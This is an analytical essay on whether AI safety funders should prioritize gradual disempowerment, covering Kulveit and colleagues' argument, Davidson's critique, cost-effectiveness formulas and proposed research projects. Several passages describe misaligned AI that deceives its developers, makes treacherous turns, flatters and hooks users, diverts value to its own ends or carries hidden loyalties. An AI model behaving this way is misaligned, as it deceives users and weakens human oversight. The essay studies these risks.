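# Should AI safety funders prioritize gradual disempowerment?

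## What gradual disempowerment means and what a funder has to decide

Gradual disempowerment is the lasting loss of human influence over society's main systems (the economy, the state and culture) as artificial intelligence replaces human participation in them, without a sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named it in *Gradual Disempowerment*, posted in January 2025, and presented a version of the paper, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a future in which people lose their say even though AI systems do more or less what their owners ask.

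The work came out of the Alignment of Complex Systems research group (ACS) in Prague, which studies systems made up of both humans and AIs. Kulveit, a physicist by training, co-founded ACS after a research post at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to his profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

AI safety funders are the foundations and donors that pay for research and policy work on catastrophic risks from AI. Much of their field developed around misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. To decide whether to fund work on gradual disempowerment alongside work on misalignment, or instead of it, funders first need to understand the argument that gradual disempowerment is a risk.

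### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues think large institutions serve ordinary people tolerably well today mainly because they need those people. Employers pay wages because they need workers, and firms make what people want because people are the customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and at least the grudging consent of everyone else. Songs, customs and political ideas have so far spread only through human minds, which puts some limit on how badly a culture can treat the people who carry it. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, acknowledges wars and pollution but cites the long record of growing populations, rising incomes and longer lives as evidence that institutions serve people tolerably well.

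People also have formal controls, such as voting and consumer choice. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that these have always depended on informal controls, so elections could continue on schedule while officials had fewer and fewer reasons to care about the result. The paper does not predict that anyone will abolish the formal controls.

AI removes the need for people when machines do most jobs better or more cheaply, including making decisions, entertaining and keeping company. This requires no malice and no single dramatic advance. Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that humans could lose control of the future even if researchers solve alignment, meaning that AIs faithfully follow the goals of the people operating them.

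Competition also pushes institutions to replace people with AI. A firm that keeps people in roles that AI fills better will lose business to a firm that does not, and armies, ministries and newspapers face similar pressure. Early adopters do not experience this as a loss. In an 80,000 Hours scenario, a financial firm's AI traders beat human traders and a politician's AI advisers win elections, so rivals copy them. Later, a corporate board tries to overrule its AI's advice and the share price drops, because the advice was better than the board's own judgement. The board still has the legal right to decide, but using it now badly damages the company. AI can also make an institution's existing faults worse, since a system told to maximise sales or viewing time will pursue that target harder than human staff would, even where doing so does not serve people's welfare.

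*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that when people lose influence in one system, they also become less able to use other systems to protect themselves. People could respond to automation by passing laws to save jobs, or by building a public culture that refuses to buy from fully automated firms. But companies that profit from replacing workers will spend part of the profit on lobbying and persuasion, which weakens these political and cultural defences and lets the companies replace more workers. The loss may eventually be irreversible, because striking, withholding taxes and refusing to carry out orders work only on someone who needs the striker, the taxpayer or the soldier.

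The catastrophe differs from ordinary delegation because it is irreversible. People hand over decisions to doctors and pilots all the time, and can take them back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could end or sideline human civilisation, counts disempowerment as permanent only if humans lose their influence and never again have a realistic means of restoring it. A fully automated economy does not by itself meet this test, and people who are permanently disempowered could still be numerous and rich. Kulveit and colleagues go further and think extinction is plausible, because keeping humans alive and well takes a lot of resources, and systems that no longer need humans would have little reason to set those resources aside.

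This argument is based on reasoning about incentives and supported by historical comparisons, not measurements. Each step describes a tendency that law or habit might restrain. The next section covers how well these steps withstand criticism.

### A state that stops living on wages

Most rich states get much of their revenue from taxing work, an example that runs through all three systems. Across the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, personal income taxes bring in roughly a quarter of tax revenue and social security contributions a similar share, according to *Bad Taxes Would Slow AI Innovation* (2026), a column from ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank. A finance ministry that depends on this revenue has a selfish reason to want people healthy, educated and employed.

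Suppose that firms replace most of their staff with AI. Income that used to go to workers now goes to whoever owns the AI systems and the computers they run on. Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, warn that AI may erode both of the main tax bases, labour income and human consumption. They also give a formula for the most that a government could raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP, which Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, reproduce:

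maximum labour tax revenue / GDP = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of national income, and ε is an elasticity that governs the size of the taxable labour base. If ε is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, the ceiling falls from about 46% of GDP when α is 0.4 to under 10% when α is 0.9. As α approaches 1, the ceiling approaches zero for any value of ε.

So the government taxes AI profits instead. Its revenue need not fall, and might well rise sharply, but it no longer depends on the citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that such a state has little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. A tax on AI, which Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass early, could close the budget gap without restoring that incentive.

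The historical comparison is with rentier states, countries whose governments depend on oil or mineral income. Irwin and colleagues name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and write that most citizens of such states live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens. But those governments have given their citizens very little political power, which fits the disempowerment argument better than poverty would.

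Meanwhile, the people who lost their wages live on payments from the state. Kulveit and colleagues point out that remedying this economic failure now depends on the government staying responsive, when it has just lost a main reason to do so. Korinek and Lockwood see a fiscal version of the same problem, in which the tax bases may erode just when the need for redistribution is greatest.

AI's influence on culture matters when people try to object. For example, people campaigning for higher taxes on AI profits and larger payments to citizens might get their news, and perhaps much of their company, from AI products owned by the firms that would pay the tax. The state, which wants those firms to stay in the country, might have its own AI tools for shaping opinion. The campaign could fail without being banned if its supporters found it harder to agree on what is happening and to act together,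 while a neighbouring country offered the firms a lower rate. The firms would then have more money to use in the next dispute.

### What sets it apart from takeover and from power concentration

AI safety has mostly focused on a scenario in which a misaligned AI seeks power, deceives its developers and at some point outmanoeuvres them to take control. Gradual disempowerment requires neither deception nor a moment when AI takes control, so it calls for different work. Preventing a takeover means testing models for hidden aims and building controls around them. Even if that succeeded for every model, the finance ministry above would still not need its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues therefore write that methods for aligning individual systems are not sufficient. Those methods can still be necessary, because a citizen whose AI adviser secretly works for someone else will not keep much influence,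 so taking gradual disempowerment seriously gives a funder no reason to value alignment research less.

Power concentration is harder to separate from gradual disempowerment. It means a small group of people gains control while most others lose it, so some humans stay in charge. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, define it in three parts: AI enables an actor to acquire power, the actor uses that power to disempower most people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. An AI-assisted coup would qualify, and so would a company that slowly became more powerful than every government.

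Gradual disempowerment and extreme power concentration share many causes. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), a profile written for 80,000 Hours, also includes the tax mechanism, in which governments lose their self-interested reason to look after citizens if AI companies supply most government revenue. In Hadshar's invented scenario, this has happened in the United States by 2032, and the executives of two AI firms end up controlling the country. The risks differ in whether anyone is in control. Power is concentrated if the executives can change direction when they want to. But if they too must follow their systems' advice or lose to a rival who does, they are about as disempowered as everyone else, though richer. A society could pass through the first condition on its way to the second, and some projects, such as protecting elections from AI-driven persuasion, would help against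 both. This makes it hard to decide which risk should get credit for a grant.

### How funders compare causes

Longtermist funders, who give great weight to effects on future generations, usually compare problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much is at stake, tractability is how much of the problem extra money or work would solve, and neglectedness is how little money and work the problem receives relative to its size. According to the EA Forum's history of the framework, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at the organisation that became Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

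For a catastrophic risk, all this fits into one line:

value of an extra dollar = p × s × r

- p is the probability that the catastrophe happens if nobody spends the extra dollar.
- s is the share of the future's value that is lost if it does happen.
- r is the fraction of the risk that the dollar removes. If a grant lowers the probability from 10% to 9.99%, then r for the whole grant is 0.1%.

The product of p and s is importance, while r combines tractability with neglectedness. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* shows how to estimate r as the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling current effort would solve, divided by the cost of current effort. As an invented example, suppose p is 10%, s is 50%, and the world spends $10 million a year on the problem. If doubling that spending would remove 1% of the risk, an extra $1 million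 would remove about 0.1% of the risk, which is worth 0.005% of the future's value. If the world were already spending $100 million a year and doubling that would also remove 1% of the risk, the extra $1 million would be worth a tenth as much.

Each term is hard to estimate for gradual disempowerment. The value of s is close to 1 if the process ends in extinction, but it could be much lower if people live on in comfort without a say. 80,000 Hours allows that some versions might look like a utopia under benevolent AI management. Estimates of p must leave out futures in which something else, such as a misaligned AI, takes control first. And r depends on there being useful work to fund. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures ranging from monitoring human influence to taxing AI revenue, but say that no one has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

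80,000 Hours warns that scale and neglectedness must refer to the same problem, and it is easy to break this rule by accident when the problem is vague. An advocate can count every way in which people might lose influence when estimating p, but count only grants labelled "gradual disempowerment" when estimating current spending. The cause will then look enormous and almost unfunded. Work on labour markets, democratic institutions and media should be included in both estimates or left out of both.

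Funders also don't give the three criteria equal weight. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* reports that over a decade its staff came to weight importance significantly more and tractability somewhat less, because a cause that looks hopeless in year two may look feasible in year five. Its example is early support for the movement to build more housing, which has since won large reforms in New York and California. This reasoning favours a cause like gradual disempowerment, but one success chosen in hindsight is weak evidence about hopeless-looking causes in general.

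### Three decisions under one word

"Prioritize" can mean at least three things to a funder, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

The cheapest option is to fund exploratory research: a few grants to people who will work out how likely the scenarios are, what early signs would look like and which interventions are worth testing. The formula understates the value of these grants because most of their return is information. If the research shows that r is tiny, the funder has saved the cost of a programme. A modest chance that the argument is right, and that a year's work would sharpen it, is enough to justify them. 80,000 Hours takes about this position, recommending more research while calling itself very uncertain how likely the scenarios are.

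A dedicated programme is a larger step. Coefficient Giving starts one only after an investigation has found enough opportunities above its cost-effectiveness bar, and doing so means hiring a leader and committing money for several years. Its staff say they will hold off on entering some areas if they cannot find the right person. The fund it launched in 2024 against lead poisoning had a strong case because the problem killed more than 1.5 million people a year, philanthropists were spending only $10–15 million annually on it, and proven remedies existed. The fund gave out $42 million in its first year. Gradual disempowerment may be as large and neglected a problem as lead poisoning, but it has no comparable remedies, so a programme would be a bet that exploratory work will find some.

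Moving money away from work on misalignment is the most demanding decision, because the funder has to believe that p × s × r is higher for the next dollar spent on gradual disempowerment than for the last dollar now going to misalignment. Showing that gradual disempowerment is the more likely catastrophe, or that fewer people work on it, would not be enough. Even if p and s were both larger, the transfer could still be a mistake if it replaced a tested misalignment project with a vague one on gradual disempowerment. A mistaken transfer is also worse than a failed exploratory grant, because it leaves a useful misalignment project unfunded in addition to wasting the money.

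## The case for making it a priority and the case for funding other risks first

Advocates and sceptics both accept that AI could leave most people without wages. They disagree about whether any humans would still be in charge if that happened, and about how much danger would remain if AI systems reliably did what people wanted.

### Why solving alignment might not be enough

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, considers gradual disempowerment the baseline outcome for any world that avoids earlier disasters. Even if every person, company and government had a superhuman AI that obeyed its user, competition would push them to stop checking its decisions, until they no longer understood what they nominally directed. This could happen without the AIs plotting or cooperating with each other. Mowshowitz's claim covers only worlds that have already survived misalignment, so a funder who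 sees a 60% chance of misalignment causing a catastrophe first could agree with him and still put the chance of gradual disempowerment below 40%.

Whether gradual disempowerment requires misaligned AI depends on what "aligned" means. Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, criticized the idea of gradual disempowerment in detail in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), and Kulveit replied underneath. Kulveit calls an AI aligned if, roughly, it does what its developer wants and approves, and resolves conflicts between those wants tolerably well. An AI could meet that standard while running a ministry that ignores its citizens. Kulveit concedes that the convincing scenarios do involve misalignment under a much stricter definition, in which an aligned AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection.

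In the same reply, Kulveit argues that if a government's AIs served the state as an institution, officials would end up just approving decisions the AIs made. If the AIs served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. Davidson answers that officials would foresee losing control to AIs that serve the state and would change the AIs' goals. He adds that an AI loyal to the state ought to pursue the state's formal aims, such as protecting its people.

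Kulveit's historical example is the British monarchy. Officials have collected customs in the king's name since about the thirteenth century, and the king once had real influence over how much they collected and how it was spent. Another commenter objected that kings lost that influence through open conflict, citing the execution of Charles I and the overthrow of James II. The history supports the idea that formal authority can outlast real control, but it's a poor model for losing control without noticing.

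Another argument is aimed at people who care only about misalignment. Commenters on Davidson's post pointed out that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, and said this was because governments need them. If people remained economically indispensable, they might survive fairly serious misalignment too. Losing that protection would make other AI failures worse, which is a reason to preserve human leverage even if gradual disempowerment would never be a catastrophe by itself.

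In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit offers an explanation for why colleagues pass over this problem. He describes researchers who keep shifting the hard part elsewhere. When asked how people will keep influence over the economy, they rely on the state, and when asked about the state, they rely on something else. Others avoid the subject or leave it to future AI. This may describe many conversations accurately, but it's weak evidence about the size of the risk, because people avoid bad arguments as well as uncomfortable ones, and leaving a problem to future AI can be a considered position.

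### Who would still hold power

Davidson grants that people will stop earning wages, but argues that humans would still keep most of the spendable money and could have superhuman AI invest it for them. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, competition could push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, since anyone with the computers can make more of them, and the AIs would have nothing left to save. If their wages stayed higher, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people.

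The replies question whether this holds for humans in general. Kulveit notes that property rights and taxes depend on a state that keeps enforcing them. A commenter answering on Kulveit's behalf added that a worker who loses their savings can earn more, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. The commenter also said that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Duvenaud said in the interview with Wiblin that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the wealth it created.

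These are good reasons to think that most people could end up poor, but much weaker reasons to think that AIs would end up rich. Restrictions on buying shares limit AIs at least as much as people, a point made in a further reply, and the aristocrats fell behind other humans.

On culture, Davidson expects AIs to produce most of what people watch and read, but expects people to keep control by choosing what to pay for. He thinks those who fall for addictive or harmful material will visibly do badly, and others will copy the people who are flourishing. Kulveit thinks this treats tastes as fixed, when culture forms them. His example is anonymous social media accounts run from India and Pakistan by people with almost no money, which he thinks influence American political debate and even Elon Musk's opinions. Davidson responds that humans will own the AIs that produce culture, and that ideas which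 damage Musk's thinking also tend to reduce his influence. But Davidson's argument depends on people recognising who is flourishing, and a culture that changes what people want could also change whom they see as flourishing.

Davidson's best argument is about the state. A few countries and companies lead in AI, and by his count dozens of people control them. If alignment works, each of these people can have a truthful superhuman adviser to warn them when they are about to lose everything. They also deal with each other repeatedly, so each has reason to keep agreements for fear of later retaliation. At worst, they could retreat to a bunker while their AIs compete and later control whatever the AIs had won. Davidson can't see how presidents and chief executives would lose power under these conditions.

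Kulveit thinks this misdescribes large organisations, whose nominal heads often serve the organisation more than they direct it. One of his co-authors on the paper imagines leaders who see the danger and still accept a deal in which they get a hundred years of wealth and power, after which nothing constrains their AI. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the rest, because they need power in the short term to have any influence in the long term. The same co-author adds that parties who agree to cooperate must decide how to divide the gains, and no division is obviously correct.

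Even if Davidson is right, his argument shows only that a few dozen people would keep their influence. Everyone else could still lose theirs, and he accepts that this could happen without a coup, because leaders don't restrain markets and competition. He classes this as power concentration, but the label makes little difference to citizens whose votes don't matter.

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and an aligned AI might govern better. On this view, refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake. A funder who agrees should lower *s*, the share of the future's value lost, for any scenario in which the AIs in charge are aligned.

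### Davidson's own version of the threat

After criticising the paper, Davidson tried to build a version of the scenario in which everyone, including the elite, loses power. It has about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms adapting models for particular customers. The AIs don't seek power, but they flatter their users, keep them hooked, and spend some of their effort on worthless projects of their own.

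In this scenario, people who tolerate AIs diverting value to their own ends get ahead of people who don't, and they adopt beliefs that excuse it, such as that an AI's preferences deserve respect or that nothing 20 years away matters. Customers dislike AIs that warn them, so companies stop selling such AIs. Rival countries can't make a deal because neither will let the other's AI inspect its systems, for fear of leaking secrets. Eventually, anyone who wants to compete has to use AIs that divert more than 99% of the value to their own ends. Nobody stops this, partly because it can happen without anyone dying.

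Davidson finds this coherent but unlikely, because radical cultural change has often needed an older generation to die off, and he expects people to live much longer.

He also doubts that AI would stay partly misaligned for long enough. Companies could have millions of AIs work on alignment for years, thinking more than 100 times faster than people. If those AIs were decent to begin with, they would make their successors better, and those successors would do the same. If they were bad enough to sabotage the work, the danger would be the familiar one of an AI takeover. Partial misalignment could persist if alignment got harder as AIs took on more complex work, or if society chose not to make AIs truthful. One of the paper's authors gave another reason: safe systems may perform so much worse than unsafe ones that competitors won't use them, even once the technical problem is solved. That reply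 seems strong, because more alignment research does not by itself remove the incentive to use unsafe systems.

Davidson then considered the same scenario, but assumed that alignment was fully solved. Companies could build truthful AIs but sell flattering ones instead, and come to believe their own marketing, so no trusted adviser raises the alarm. He found this more persuasive than he had expected, but still thinks the risk is small, because AIs will have to be truthful wherever people can check them, and the companies' own employees will want honest answers.

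He guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power despite solved alignment are "10X less likely" than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He reached this estimate after a couple of days with the paper and called his notes very rough. The ratio doesn't cover gradual disempowerment in general, because it leaves out the versions he finds more believable. These are the partly misaligned world just described and gradual power concentration, in which most people lose their leverage and a few keep theirs.

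### Whether people would stand by

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a sociological objection to gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that the public in them puts up too little resistance because the scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process down. People interpret a new technology, organise around their interpretation, and change what happens next.

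Jedlička's "social singularity" is the point at which the expectation of very powerful AI provokes a reaction large enough to redirect AI development before that AI arrives. His examples of resistance to technology include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811–1812, the Swing Riots against threshing machines in 1830–1834, and the recent strikes in creative industries over AI. He expects a bloc of people whose livelihoods depend on AI to oppose a bloc of people who have lost theirs. He also expects countries to diverge, which makes a uniform global slide less likely. The European Union, for example, may be better able to cushion job losses than the United States.

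The criticism is partly unfair. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance through laws and consumer choices, and argue that it would fail because companies would spend their profits on lobbying and persuasion. Jedlička does not estimate how often resistance succeeds, and acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct impact. He also accepts that a suppressed revolt can entrench the existing order for decades, and that the gradual scenarios might unfold for a long time before unrest interrupts them.

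His argument is still a reason to think a smooth, unopposed slide into disempowerment is less likely. It may also make acting early more valuable, since strikes and protests work best while employers and governments still need the people taking part. But it also implies that open conflict is a possible outcome, and a funder who helps people resist AI could make that conflict worse.

### What a tenfold gap means for a grant

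Suppose a funder accepts Davidson's ratio and thinks both catastrophes would destroy the same share of the future's value. With value equal to *p* × *s* × *r*, where *r* is the fraction of the risk that a dollar removes, the next dollar does equal good in either field when:

*r* for gradual disempowerment = 10 × *r* for misalignment

If $1 million of misalignment work removes 0.01% of the risk from misalignment, $1 million spent on gradual disempowerment has to remove 0.1% of the risk from gradual disempowerment, ten times the share, to do as much good. If gradual disempowerment left people living comfortably but without a say, and that lost only half as much value as a misalignment catastrophe, the money would have to remove 20 times the share.

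Neglect could make up much of the difference. If doubling current effort would solve the same share of either problem, extra money would do as much good on gradual disempowerment as on misalignment if gradual disempowerment now receives a tenth of the funding. But Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, calls it "much less shovel-ready as a discipline" and thinks that work on treacherous turns, in which an AI behaves well until it can seize control, is still underfunded. If doubling the effort on gradual disempowerment would solve only a fifth as much, its funding would have to be a fiftieth of misalignment's for extra money to do equal good.

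Davidson's ratio leaves out some versions of gradual disempowerment, and counting them changes the result a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability is 10% for takeover by power-seeking AI, 1% for total disempowerment with alignment solved, 2% for the partly misaligned version and 3% for gradual power concentration. If the harms were equal, the expected harm from takeover would be 10 times that from the solved-alignment version, but only about 1.7 times that from the three gradual risks combined. The smaller multiple applies to a project that reduced all three, and the larger one to a project that helped only with the solved-alignment version. The funder therefore has to ask which scenarios a project would affect, and must not count the same benefit again under power concentration.

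Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, starts from a much higher estimate of the competing risk. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), he says he works on misalignment because he thinks it is "pretty likely to disempower all humans". ("The intelligence curse" is Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's name for the economic part of gradual disempowerment.) He doubts that the loss of human jobs would kill huge numbers of people or disempower everyone, though he finds substantial concentration of power quite plausible. Greenblatt spent about an hour and a half on the post and doesn't defend these odds, so it gives funders an experienced researcher's opinion without an argument for it.

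In reply, Laine defends a less exact way of choosing causes. Laine argues that the interests of the powerful have matched those of ordinary people remarkably well for 200 years, and that it makes sense to protect that match without a step-by-step account of how losing it ends in disaster. Laine compares this to opposing communism in the 1950s, before there was consensus that markets would produce better living standards. The analogy justifies concern, but it doesn't show whether the next million dollars would do more good in work on gradual disempowerment than in misalignment research.

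### Whether the work can wait

Davidson thinks most work on gradual disempowerment can wait. By the time an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup is apparent, it may be too late to respond, and whoever is behind it will fight back. A gradual loss of influence, by contrast, is visible as it happens. People will understand the problem better once it starts, they will have powerful AI to help them respond, and if everyone is losing influence, everyone has a reason to act.

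Mowshowitz agrees that asking an aligned AI to solve the problem could work, but wouldn't make it the main plan. Some decisions can't be reversed, such as releasing very capable models to everyone, and some defences take years to build. Gradual disempowerment might also take only a few years.

A similar disagreement appeared in the comments on Forethought's launch announcement in March 2025. An unnamed member of the team doubted that working on gradual disempowerment was as valuable as other projects. The commenter thought that people would probably foresee the bad scenarios and stop them, especially with AI help, that the likelier scenarios might be more alien than bad, and that where the outcome was bad, changing course seemed particularly hard. Krueger, who also co-wrote the paper, replied that many people, including in AI safety, were failing to see the problem coming, and that seeing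 it would not be enough because each actor does better by carrying on. He called it a fallacy to assume that other people will deal with a problem if it is real. He thought the problem was neglected, might need a lot of work to become tractable, and was important enough to deserve that work.

The Forethought member treats the problem as both easy to stop and hard to influence. These claims are consistent if a future society with advanced AI could stop the process but a few researchers today could not. Krueger's best answer is that early work can make the problem more tractable. Forethought has no single position on this. Its co-founder William MacAskill, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, includes gradual disempowerment in an illustrative list of areas that should get more people and money, though not in equal shares.

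80,000 Hours takes a middle position. Its exploratory profile recommends more research but lists reasons for doubt, including that advanced AI may solve the problem by default and that there may be no good solutions. The profile discloses that Coefficient Giving is 80,000 Hours' largest funder and also lists Coefficient Giving as a place to do relevant work, so it isn't a fully independent second opinion for a grantmaker there.

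How much time gradual disempowerment has to develop depends on takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If takeoff takes months, people have little time to lose influence gradually before a misaligned AI, or whoever controls the strongest AI, takes power, so money would do more against those risks. Greenblatt suspects that takeoff will be too fast for greater public awareness to help much. If takeoff takes decades, people have longer to lose their influence but also longer to notice and respond, so a slow takeoff makes the problem more likely while strengthening Davidson's case for waiting. A takeoff of a few years may be the worst, because competition would have time to replace people with AI before most legislatures could catch up.

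A funder who is unsure how fast takeoff will be can discount the value of work on gradual disempowerment accordingly. If the work were worthless in a very fast takeoff, a 20% chance of one would cut its expected value by a fifth, and an 80% chance by four fifths. Some of the work might still be useful in that case, though. Laine expects efforts to raise public awareness to lose value quickly as takeoff gets faster, but notes that faster AI progress would also let people build up their own power faster before AI replaces their labour.

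## Whether there are concrete projects that would reduce the risk

Researchers have proposed many well-defined projects to reduce the risk of gradual disempowerment, some of them cheap, but nobody has yet shown that any of them lowers it. This partly supports sceptics, who say that funders have little concrete to pay for. For every proposal below, *r*, the fraction of the risk that a dollar removes, is still a guess.

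### The remedies in the original paper

Kulveit and colleagues divide possible responses into four groups: measuring how much influence people have, limiting the influence of AI, strengthening human control, and aligning whole social systems with human interests.

The easiest projects to picture are limits on AI. Governments could require human approval for critical decisions, stop AI systems from owning assets, or tax AI revenue and spend some of the proceeds on keeping people employed in important sectors. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps. Each one means giving up something valuable, so companies have a reason to evade it, and a country that adopts strict limits alone may fall behind others.

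Human approval has another weakness, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes as the irony of automation. People who supervise a capable system lose the skill and familiarity they would need to step in, which matter most in rare, difficult cases. For example, a ministry could require an official to sign every decision, even as that official understood less each year.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest strengthening human control through faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI outputs that people can understand, better forecasting tools, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests. They doubt that giving citizens more direct power would be enough, because a direct democracy would be more exposed to AI's effects on culture. Their ideas for aligning whole social systems are the least developed. They call for fundamental research into "ecosystem alignment",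 meaning how to preserve human values in a civilisation of interacting people, institutions and AIs. They admit that nobody has a compelling picture of what success would look like, so a grant here would pay people to define the problem. Even for military AI alone, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for more exploratory research and a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment.

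The only numbers on how well remedies might work come from a simulation. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, modelled institutions that chase visible crises, lose their experts and delegate more to AI. Without remedies, people's capacity to govern fell past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years. With formal ways to challenge AI decisions and guaranteed attention for high-impact problems, this took 25 to 35 years. These figures follow from the model's assumptions rather than data on real institutions, so a funder can't use them to determine *r*. But if they were roughly right, the delay would matter a lot to anyone who shares Davidson's hope that later AI will help to solve the problem.

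### What a grant would buy

In May 2025 Raymond Douglas, a co-author of the paper, published *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*, a list of work for other people to take up. Most of the projects fall under measurement, economics and social science, governance, or technical research. Douglas guessed that a capable undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours. At that rate, starting a project would cost little. Douglas also offered to comment on the first ten one-page plans that anyone sent, and later reported receiving seven.

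In economics and social science, Douglas wants researchers to stop treating property rights, money and legal rights as fixed. Many existing models assume these will hold, but Davidson and Kulveit disagree about whether they will. The list also includes historical cases to study, such as the Meiji Restoration in Japan, company rule in India, and Norway, which has oil wealth without the politics of a rentier state. A grant for the Norwegian case would fund a political scientist for perhaps a year to explain why oil money did not make the government less accountable. One plausible answer is that Norway was already a democracy with a working tax system when it found the oil. If the research supported that, it would be a good argument for settling who controls AI revenue before most of it arrives, though the study would reduce the risk only if a government acted on it.

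Douglas lists governance tools that AI might make possible, such as neutral mediators and ways to disclose one fact while keeping the rest private. Private disclosure could ease the fear of inspection that prevents a deal between rival countries in Davidson's scenario. A grant could pay engineers and lawyers to build a system that lets one company check a single claim about another's AI, such as whether it has a hidden loyalty, without seeing anything else. If the system worked, governments could copy it. Laine, replying to Greenblatt, expects governments to adopt new ways of coordinating more readily once someone else has tried them at scale. The main difficulty is that nobody can yet reliably check an AI for hidden loyalties, even with full access.

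The technical projects include simulations in which hundreds of AI agents interact, to see how ideas spread among them and whether they can cooperate to escape bad situations. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, writes that ACS had begun similar work, having AIs bargain and negotiate with each other, but cut it to almost nothing because it had no funding for the large amount of engineering and computing required. A grant would pay for both. The experiments would show how much worse a weak AI does when it negotiates with a strong one, and whether particular rules narrow the gap. The results could change which policies are worth pursuing, because several of the proposals below depend on ordinary people's AIs holding their own against corporate ones.

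### An indicator that could trigger action

Measurement is the project Douglas most wanted to do personally but was not working on. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of GDP that AI produces, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, the proportion of popular culture that people create, and the complexity of new laws, as a rough sign of whether people can still understand them. These statistics would help only if someone decided beforehand which levels are bad and who must respond.

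Suppose a national benefits agency uses AI to recommend who should get disability payments, and staff approve or reject each recommendation. To test this oversight, auditors could add invented claims, each with a recommendation they know is wrong, and record how many of the errors staff catch. This would be a better test than counting how often staff overrule the AI, since that number could fall because the AI has improved or because staff have stopped checking. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also treats the quality of oversight as something researchers can measure from behaviour.

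If staff caught 80% of the planted errors in the first year, for example, the legislature could set a floor of 60% (both figures are invented). If the catch rate stayed below the floor for two consecutive quarters, the agency would have to give each reviewer fewer cases and have staff decide some claims without AI, which would also keep their skills in use. The national audit office would run the test, since the agency has a reason to overstate its own results. The legislature would need to set the floor early, before the agency came to depend on the AI and could argue that slowing down was too expensive. A grant could pay for a year's pilot in one willing agency. Claimants would benefit by keeping a real chance of having a person reverse a bad decision.

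The pilot would still cover only a small part of the problem, because staff might catch every planted error while citizens lost all influence over the agency's purpose. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also points out that any score of human influence depends on judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count.

Most indicators published in 2026 don't specify a level that would trigger action. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies track how their researchers spend their time, which actions AI systems may take without approval, and how well human review catches defects in AI-produced work. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much of their own research AI has taken over. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), neither company has proposed a level at which it would limit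 automation, and none of the figures measures whether staff still understand the work.

The law has a similar gap. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) reviews 32 AI governance frameworks and finds none that sets a threshold for total job losses or requires anyone to monitor wages, inequality and participation in work. A firm could comply fully with the European Union's rules on AI in hiring while eliminating thousands of jobs. The paper proposes a measure of human welfare to fill the gap. It also warns that economic indicators can stay steady through extensive automation and then change abruptly. If that is right, a trigger based on gradual decline could go off too late.

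### The missing office jobs

Employment figures already exist and governments already respond to them, so they might seem a natural place to start. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued on its 2005–2019 trend. *1m+ missing jobs*, an Axios article (Irwin and Brown, 2026), reports that there were about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with about 33.4 million on that trend. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Employers had mostly held back on hiring rather than laid people off.

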